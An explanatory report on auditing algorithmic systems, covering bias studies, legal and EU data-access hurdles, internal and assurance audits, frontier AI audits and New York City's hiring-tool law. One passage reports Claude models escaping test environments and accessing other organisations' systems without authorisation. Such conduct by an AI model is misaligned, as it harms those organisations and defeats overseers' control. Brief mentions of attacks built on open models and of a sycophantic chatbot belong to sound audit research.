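A gap of two percentage points means a fifth fewer callbacks for one group, but an auditor who sent only 300 applications per group would detect it about 14% of the time. A vendor could run such a test and truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference, even though the test would probably have missed a gap of this size. Readers of any audit that reports no bias should therefore look for the smallest gap it could have detected. Auditors can often manage with fewer applications if they send both versions to the same employer and compare the pairs, though an employer who receives two very similar résumés may notice the test.

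### Who saw the job advertisement

Bias can arise before anyone applies for a job or a home. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Facebook showed job and housing advertisements to different groups even when the advertiser had asked for the same audience. The US housing department had just sued Facebook over discrimination in advertising, and the company had replied that there was "no evidence" its delivery system played a part.

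As Facebook customers, the researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of real advertisements that led to real websites, and used the reports that Facebook gives every advertiser. To get random audiences, they generated lists of a million valid phone numbers each, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. They ran all the advertisements in each experiment at the same time, so that time of day could not explain any difference between them.

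Facebook reported the sex of the people it reached but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's voter records, which are public and list each voter's race. They uploaded only white voters from one set of regions and only Black voters from another. When Facebook reported where it had shown an advertisement, they could infer the race of the people who had seen it. They also built an audience with the regions swapped, to check that they were measuring race and not geography.

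The researchers requested the same audience for each job advertisement, but the audiences reached were different. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Some housing advertisements reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black.

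Ali and colleagues also found some evidence of the cause. Changing only the daily budget shifted an advertisement's audience from over 55% men when the budget was very low to under 45% when it was high, which fits the theory that women cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them. The researchers also made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square, and Facebook still delivered them to different audiences. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

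About 10% of the advertisements in the race experiments went to people outside the chosen regions, whose race the researchers couldn't infer. The researchers made no claim about job and housing advertisements in general, because they had tested only their own. But they showed that an employer could ask for a neutral audience and still reach mostly men. An auditor who tested only the employer's hiring software would miss this, because women who didn't see the advertisement would not be among the applicants.

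### A platform and a set of language models

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports a sock puppet audit of TikTok before the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers created hundreds of accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia, had each watch Democratic or Republican videos, and recorded what TikTok recommended next. In 323 experiments between April and November 2024, the accounts viewed about 394,000 videos. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares and comments. This is good evidence that TikTok made unequal recommendations to accounts that behaved alike. It doesn't show that anyone at TikTok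 intended this, and real users, who skip, search and follow friends, may have received a different mix.

Language models that score résumés are much easier to test, because anyone can pay to use them and no recruiter has to read the applications. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs under randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores than similar candidates. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, these differences would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points, a gap an auditor could hardly detect by sending applications to employers.

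Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a different pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The two teams used different models and instructions, so their findings need not conflict. The results do suggest that one can learn little about a particular employer's product by testing a language model, because the product has its own instructions and cut-off. All the models An and colleagues tested are also several generations old.

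### What outsiders miss

Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) observe in *Auditing Algorithms* that what algorithms select is changeable and short-lived. A platform may change its ranking halfway through a test, so an auditor who ran male accounts in March and female accounts in April could mistake the change for discrimination. Running both at once prevents this error, but another team still can't repeat a March test in June. Personalisation can also give two identical accounts different results because of where they connect from or what they clicked first, so the auditor needs several copies of each account to learn how much variation is ordinary.

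Outsiders have no way to submit test cases to some systems. A journalist could compare how the benefits program ranks two claims that differ only in nationality only if the city let them submit both. Filing false claims could be a crime, and claimants never see their rankings. ProPublica could audit COMPAS because it obtained real defendants' scores through a public records request, but few private companies have to answer such requests.

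Outside audits also take up other people's time without their consent. Sandvig and colleagues accept this when the question is important enough, which they say was not the case in a 2001 study of customer service. A business professor at Columbia University sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning, and two dozen owners sued. A few thousand automated requests would hardly burden a large platform, so an audit by computer may well do less harm than the fake job applications that researchers have long sent to employers.

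### The legal risk

Most platforms' terms of service forbid scraping and fake accounts. In the United States, auditors used to fear prison more than a breach of these terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and in 2014 it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access. Sandvig and colleagues cite Andrew Auernheimer, who was sentenced to three and a half years after collecting data from a public website of the phone company AT&T. An appeals court threw out his conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. One of the four researchers had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

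The criminal risk has since fallen. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the law, and in 2020 a federal court in Washington held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited one of the Act's main offences to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy covers the search for security flaws but does not clearly cover a test for racial bias, and a later administration can withdraw it.

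Platforms can also stop an audit by suing for breach of contract or closing the auditor's accounts. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were using a browser extension to donate the political advertisements they saw. The researchers had not broken into anything, but they lost access to the platform they were studying. Sandvig and colleagues proposed "regulation toward auditability", including an exception in computer crime law for audits in the public interest and public funding for them. The law could also help by stopping companies from enforcing terms that forbid such audits, just as a landlord cannot avoid a test for housing discrimination by putting up a sign against testers.

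### Asking large platforms for data under EU law

Platforms used to give researchers some data voluntarily. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act makes sharing data a legal duty for online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, about 45 million people. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which counts as a search engine, to the list of covered services in August 2026.

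Article 40 of the Act offers two routes, both for studying "systemic risks" such as illegal content or damage to elections. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for data that are already public. Under Article 40(4), they can seek internal data, but a national regulator must approve them first. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. The applicant must:

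1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose who funds the research;
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
5. show that the data and the period requested are necessary and proportionate;
6. study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
7. publish the results free of charge.

Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, decides most applications because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Applicants can file with the regulator in their own country, but that regulator only gives an opinion. According to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*, the regulators have 80 working days to check an application and draw up a formal request to the platform. The platform can then ask for changes to the request and for mediation.

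Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar, wanted to know how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's research interface failed to return, and for internal material such as reported content and moderation guidelines. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. It met the conditions on disclosing funding and on the purpose of the research, so the regulator seems to have objected to the team's evidence and safeguards, not to the subject. The team had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official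 language of the Irish authority.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the request like a grant application, although it was a legal procedure that a court might later review. They advise others to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and they defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data. These standards are fair, but they favour large universities that have such staff. A small research group, or one that needs an answer before the next election, would struggle to meet them.

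Other applicants have had no more success. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, all still under assessment. By mid-September, nearly eleven months after the portal opened, regulators had not approved any, according to notes in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) on a lecture by the data researcher Katrin Weller. Weller noted that platforms call their data too sensitive for researchers but regularly sell such data.

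The route to public data has produced more, though the outcome depends heavily on the platform. Another conference report on Snurblog, media researcher Axel Bruns's blog, says that X rejects about three quarters of applications while TikTok has approved about three quarters. Approved researchers may still get incomplete data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) explains that platforms decide which formats, account types and historical records to include, and that the data can differ from what ordinary users see. Donated data or scraped pages would let researchers check what is missing.

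The European Commission can fine a platform that refuses researchers access to data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X had obstructed access to public data (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, so a platform has more to lose by ignoring a researcher than it did when access was voluntary.

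None of this would help a researcher who wanted to study the city's benefits program. The Digital Services Act covers only large platforms and search engines. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no right to data from high-risk systems. They want the EU to create that right, and to extend access under the Digital Services Act to journalists and campaign groups. Until then, anyone who wants to examine the program's records needs the city's permission or a regulator's powers.

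## Auditing a system with access to its data, code and staff

An auditor's access to a system can vary widely. The city in the benefits example might give an auditor a login that accepts invented claims and returns their rankings. It might also share the case files and the program's code, and let the auditor spend an afternoon with the engineer who chose what the program predicts. Two equally skilled auditors could reach opposite conclusions because the city gave them different access.

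### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only a system's outputs miss too much. At the time, voluntary outside audits of the leading AI systems had mostly relied on outputs. The paper distinguishes "white-box" access to a model's inner workings from "outside-the-box" access to the data, documents and people around it. The table lists data separately from documents and staff because an organisation can give access to one without the other.

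| Access | What the auditor receives | A question that the levels above it in the table can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A way to submit claims and see their rankings | Does a claim move up if only the nationality changes? |
| Data and logs | Training data, past rankings and the results of investigations | How many honest families has the program sent investigators to? |
| Model internals | The model's parameters and intermediate calculations | Does the model track whether a claimant is disabled, although no field records it? |
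| Documents and staff | Design papers, internal test results and interviews | Did the vendor know about false accusations before the sale, and what did it do? |

Auditors often need several levels at once, since nobody can test a program by reading its documents.

Outputs alone are weak evidence that a system is free of faults, because claims vary in more ways than anyone can test. An auditor who submits 10,000 invented claims and finds no fault may have missed a failure that only a rare combination of details triggers. Outputs also don't show what each part of the system does. If the vendor has added a filter that removes pensioners from the top of the list, an auditor who sees only the final list can't tell how the underlying model rates pensioners.

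An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate how a small change to each input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail. Researchers created some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models at the time, by first developing them on an open model whose internals they could see. Internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might tell liberals and conservatives what they want to hear. If a second program could not identify the politics a user had revealed from the chatbot's internal state, that would be stronger evidence against the fault than hundreds of test conversations that showed no problem. These methods are still imperfect, and the second program might miss information that is there.

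Data and documents help auditors find the causes of a system's problems. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Auditors who read the developer's own test results can also focus on what the developer didn't test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Outputs show how the system would behave in use, and testing them works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because black-box access can be necessary without being enough. How much more an auditor needs depends on the system. For the benefits program, the results of past investigations would probably reveal more than the model's parameters, just as patients' records revealed the bias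 in the American health algorithm. A model's internals matter more for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

### An internal audit, step by step

An organisation's own staff have the easiest access. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for auditing a product before launch. The auditors judge the product against the company's declared principles, such as privacy or non-discrimination. The benefits program's vendor could follow this procedure after the city's trial, in which 1,500 of the 2,000 households investigated had done nothing wrong.

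1. **Scoping.** The auditors confirm which principles apply, look at how similar products have fared, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They barely touch the program at this stage. They note that a false accusation can cost a family its home.
2. **Mapping.** They record who built what and interview the engineers, because decisions that each made sense separately can cause harm together. They also start a list of possible failures, a method from safety engineering. One team had chosen to predict overpayments because the city had data on them. Another had set the cut-off to fill 2,000 investigation slots, and nobody had asked how many people above it would be honest.
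3. **Collecting documents.** They check the files against a list and have the engineers write whatever is missing. The files should include a "model card", which describes what the model is for and how well it works for different groups, and a "datasheet", which describes where the data came from. The datasheet reveals that most of the training cases began with tips from neighbours.
4. **Testing.** They start with the failures they ranked as most serious, and invent cases designed to make the program go wrong. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. Changing a claim from two adults to one moves it sharply up the list. In the trial records, investigators had wrongly pursued 900 of 4,000 single-parent households (22.5%), but only 600 of the other 36,000 (1.7%).
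5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and write a summary report. They keep all the documents in a "design history file", so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented products. One is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During mapping, the auditors find that it would work badly for some autistic people and for people from cultures where being photographed is a formal occasion. They could recommend training the model on more varied data and turning the feature on only if the customer agrees. The other product screens reports of child abuse, and the auditors might recommend cancelling it.

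An internal audit can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it. But the company writes the principles, and the procedure sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and present internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny. The audit documents could later help an outside auditor if the company agrees to release them.

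### An assurance audit, step by step

An assurance audit is narrower, and its result is meant for outsiders. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) modelled theirs on the financial audit in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. An independent auditor gives a formal opinion on whether a system meets public criteria taken from a law or standard. The researchers all worked for BABL AI, which sells such audits, so they know the practical problems but also have a business interest in the method.

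**Fixed criteria.** Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for New York City's law on hiring software, covering statistical comparisons, management and risk assessment. Suppose a regulator adapts them into four criteria for benefits software:

1. The vendor has published the share of people wrongly investigated among men and women, and among disabled and non-disabled claimants.
2. It has justified its choice of data and cut-off.
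3. A named manager answers for the risk of bias and has the power to change the product.
4. It has completed a risk assessment that identifies and evaluates risks of bias.

The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the program works, and the vendor submits documents for each criterion. The auditor then checks whether the documents are accurate, for example by watching the vendor's staff repeat a calculation or by reading messages that show whether the named manager ever intervened.

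In this version the vendor does the testing and the auditor checks it. Lam and colleagues argue that this is cheaper for large organisations and keeps the auditor separate from the testing, since people who run a test themselves are poorly placed to judge its rigour. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, which is an important advantage because a vendor that selects the data can do the calculations correctly on the wrong cases. An auditor could reduce the problem by recalculating the main figures from the city's raw records.

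**Sampling.** The steps Lam and colleagues describe don't include a sampling rule, but an auditor who can't open all 2,000 investigation files has to choose some. If 100 files recorded the wrong outcome, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. If 20 files were wrong, the same sample would miss them all 54% of the time, and the auditor would need about 280 files to reduce that risk to 5%. The audit report should therefore give the sample size. The auditor must also draw the sample from the full list, because a vendor that picks the files could leave out those with errors.

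**Formal opinion.** The auditor publishes a report on whether the system met each criterion, with an overall outcome and an opinion. The report can also state the level of assurance, either "limited" or "reasonable". Financial auditors choose among four defined opinions, including a disclaimer, in which they decline to give an opinion and explain why. AI auditors have no agreed set of opinions, so a reader has to read the criteria to know what a pass means.

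### What the two reports would contain

| Subject | The vendor's internal report | The outside assurance report |
|---|---|---|
| False accusations | Investigators wrongly pursued 22.5% of single-parent households and 1.7% of others | The vendor published the required figures for sex and disability, and calculated them correctly: criterion met |
| Data and target | Neighbours' tips shaped the training data, and predicting overpayments catches honest mistakes | The vendor gave written reasons for its data and cut-off: criterion met |
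| Responsibility | The engineers who must make each repair, with dates | A named manager has the necessary powers: criterion met |
| Risk assessment | The full list of failures, with ratings | The vendor identified and evaluated risks of bias: criterion met |
| Conclusion | Delay the launch until payments continue during investigations | The program meets all four criteria |
| Readers | The vendor's managers | Anyone |

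Both reports could be accurate, and a claimant would see only the favourable one. The first criterion requires the vendor to publish certain figures but sets no limits on their values, and none of the criteria mentions single parents. Lam and colleagues warn that an audit can achieve no more than the rules behind it, and that narrow rules can turn it into a checklist exercise.

A good auditor could still find the problem. Lam and colleagues expect auditors who read the risk assessment to alert those who check the statistics. In their example, a hiring tool spreads candidates over several pages, and recruiters mostly contact those on the first page, so the statistics should account for page position. If the benefits vendor hands over its internal report, the auditor can ask why the published figures leave out single parents. But a vendor that expects this may tell its staff to write less down.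 A regulator could respond by adding a criterion with a limit, for instance that no group in the risk assessment may be wrongly investigated at more than twice the rate of other claimants.

### The price of access

Outside auditors usually have to accept conditions in exchange for access. Lam and colleagues report that auditors publish neither the results nor the procedures of most audits, often because the client's contract requires confidentiality. The client may also set the scope. If the contract covers only differences between men and women, an auditor who notices a disparity affecting single parents has no instruction to investigate it and may not be allowed to disclose it, while a journalist with weaker evidence could publish it immediately.

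Companies have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, because a competitor could copy a leaked model and criminals could misuse it. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk while still giving auditors access. A developer can let auditors run tests remotely on its own servers, so the model stays there. It can also give them a mock version for preparing tests, or have them work in a secure room on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. Some risk remains, because an auditor could reconstruct the model from some intermediate calculations. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also point out that developers regularly recruit from one another, and that departing employees may pose a greater risk than auditors.

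The fear of leaks is a much better reason to protect the code than to hide the conclusions. A contract can forbid the auditor to disclose how the program calculates a score but still let the auditor publish how often it flags honest people. The parties could also agree before testing which figures the auditor will publish regardless of the result. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose at least what access they had and which methods they used, because readers otherwise can't tell whether an audit that found no problems was thorough or had little chance of finding any.

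### Comparing the test with real use

A firm that knows it is being tested can behave differently during the test. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) examines audits in which a platform provides a special interface for the auditor. The platform could connect a fair model to that interface and use a discriminatory one on the public. An auditor with no other source of information can't detect the switch.

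Their remedy is to compare the answers with a second source that the firm doesn't control. In the benefits example, the auditor could take 500 claims that the program ranked last March, submit them again through the vendor's test interface, and compare the results with the city's own logs. Some differences would be innocent, because the vendor may have updated the program or the city may have corrected a claimant's address. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that the second source needn't match the first perfectly, as long as the auditor can estimate how much the two should differ. Mismatches concentrated among single parents would be much more suspicious than the same number spread evenly across claimants.

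The second source has to be independent of whoever might cheat. City logs are a good check on the vendor, but if the auditor also suspects the city, letters that claimants kept would at least show whom the city investigated.

### Outside audits of leading AI developers

General-purpose models raise the same problems on a larger scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify the safety and security claims of companies building the most capable models. Today these companies grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

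Under the proposal, auditors would have secure access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, management records and staff. The depth would depend on which of four "assurance levels" the audit aimed for. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for developers of such models. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

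Examining the whole company matters because a model can do damage before its release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. An auditor who tested only the released product could miss such incidents.

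Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public could get a summary or a redacted version. Findings would lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer held, since a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days. The redactions are the weak point, because readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph was removed to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassing the company. The auditor could state how many findings the public version omits, and why. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain business from the plan, though the paper also calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties.

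The United States has since adopted a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

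| Matter | What the companies have agreed | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | To hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
| Criteria | To have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 | What the standards will require |
| Access | No reported terms | Whether auditors may examine model internals, training data and incident records, or interview staff |
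| Publication | Reports to a board committee, which should aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether regulators or the public will see any findings |
| Legal force | A voluntary promise | Whether any of it will become law |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the audits have no completion date. An assurance audit needs fixed criteria, but the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Those standards will be internal, so the auditors may judge each company against rules it wrote itself, as Raji and colleagues' internal auditors do.

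Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Experts including the computer scientist Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The auditor reports to the board committee, whose job is to make sure that the company fixes any problems. But the directors owe their position to the company, and the people affected by its models can't question them. A company that wanted outsiders to trust the result could add the missing terms to the auditor's contract now, including access to incident records and a promise to publish the main findings.

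## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City requires outside audits of hiring software, whereas the companies that signed the White House accord volunteered for theirs. Under Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law to require independent audits of commercial machine-learning systems, so it has a longer record than any similar scheme.

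### Which tools and employers the law covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law applies to jobs done at least part of the time at a New York office and to remote jobs attached to one. The law covers promotion as well as hiring, and it applies at every stage where a tool screens candidates. Software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply is exempt, because those people are not yet candidates.

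The law applies only to tools that meet two tests. To meet the technical test, a tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to make a prediction or classification, and the computer must work out which inputs matter and how much. A points system whose weights a manager sets by hand is therefore exempt, even if the manager chose the weights to discriminate.

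The other test concerns how the employer uses the tool, which must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet these tests. If two companies buy the same program for scoring résumés, the one that gives the score more weight than anything else needs an audit, while the one that gives the score and an interview equal weight doesn't. An applicant to the second company can't see the weights and has no formal way to dispute them.

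Vendors have no duties under the law, though they may commission an audit and offer it to their customers. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped build or use the tool. The department doesn't approve auditors.

At least ten business days before using such a tool, employers must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and what it assesses. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that an employer need not offer a human review unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability, although some summaries describe the accommodation request as a right to opt out.

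Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the maximum total is unclear. A single violation that lasted all year could cost $547,500. In August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still directed employers to the original law, rule and guidance.

### What the auditor calculates

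For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance to the next stage. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its applicants who score above the median for the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor must calculate these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

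Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 50 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Impact ratio | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 |

The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule used by US federal agencies. The agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a hiring practice harms one group. If the tool had selected one woman fewer, the ratio would be 0.78. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 may be able to justify the practice, for instance by showing that a test measures something the job requires, and an employer with a higher ratio can still lose a discrimination case.

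Local Law 144 uses this calculation but sets no pass mark. Employers must publish the ratio whatever it is, but the law doesn't require them to stop using a tool, even one with a ratio of 0.3. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The city relied on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to buy fairer ones to protect their reputations.

*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reproduces an audit that the firm ConductorAI prepared for the broadcaster NBC, using data on about four million applicants. The impact ratio was 0.99 for men and 1 for women. Asian applicants had the highest scoring rate of any racial group, and Native American applicants had an impact ratio of 0.85. The auditor could have left out all 29,612 Native American applicants, because the rules allow an audit to omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

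### What a good ratio can conceal

A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, 15 men and 5 women, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.33.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Ratios multiply from one stage to the next. If a résumé screen and a video assessment of those who pass it each have a ratio of 0.85 for women, women's chance of getting through both is 72% of men's (0.85 × 0.85). That is below the four-fifths line, but separate audits would put each tool above it.

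Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose one company contributes data on 500 men and 500 women to a pool of 100,000 applicants, half of them women. The tool selects half of that company's male applicants and a quarter of its female applicants, a ratio of 0.5. If the other employers select half of their male applicants and half of their female applicants, the pooled ratio is 0.995.

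Even an accurate ratio compares only how often each group's applicants advance. It can't show whether the tool rejected qualified people, and a tool with equal selection rates may still have unequal error rates, which were at issue in the COMPAS dispute.

### Applicants of unknown sex

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor has to report how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x more applicants are unknown, then the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

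s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower bound assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected every one of them. The upper bound assumes that it selected them all.

Suppose 50 people of unknown sex also applied in the example above. The women's selection rate could be as low as 40/150, or 0.27, and as high as 90/150, or 0.6. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio from about 0.53 to 1.2. At the top of this range, women would be the most selected group, and under the city's formula men would have a ratio of 0.83.

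This calculation keeps the men's rate at 0.5. If the unknown applicants could be any mix of men and women, the range widens slightly, running from about 0.52 to 1.3. If half of them are women, as among the known applicants, and the men's rate stays the same, the range narrows to between 0.64 and 1.04. Even then, readers can't tell from a published ratio of 0.8 whether the tool favours men or treats the sexes alike.

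### Searching for the audits

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

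The documents were hard to find. When students failed to find an audit, they had clicked through an average of 19 pages. Employers put their audits in website footers, FAQ pages and drop-down menus, among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't apply to its tool.

A low count doesn't prove that employers broke the law. An employer without an audit on its site may not use such a tool, may have judged its tool exempt, or may have an audit it won't publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has complied. Their sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants.

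Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Employers may have bought good tools, or employers with bad results may have kept their audits private. One employer had removed its audit before the search began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues don't know why the employer removed the audit, because it didn't reply to them.

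### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one position. The reports came from 31 organisations, some of them vendors. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

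In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure is a share of audits, while the other study's nine out of 386 is a count of individual ratios. A full audit has about 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for the combinations. If one of them is 0.75, the whole audit is included in the 53%, even if the other 22 are above 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues counted the results for sex, race and the combinations separately, 23% of these results had a ratio below 0.8, and none of those was for sex alone.

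A ratio below 0.8 is not always a sign of bias. In a group of 20 applicants, two or three decisions can push the ratio below that threshold by chance, and the department does not require any particular test of statistical significance.

The missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where every unknown applicant belonged to the same group and the tool rejected them all. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools are biased, but both show that many of the published ratios are weak evidence that a tool is unbiased.

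Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few records, but set no standard for it. Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell what type of data another 9% used. One auditor produced the candidates' scores with a random number generator, and another's test data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither audit could measure how the tool treats people.

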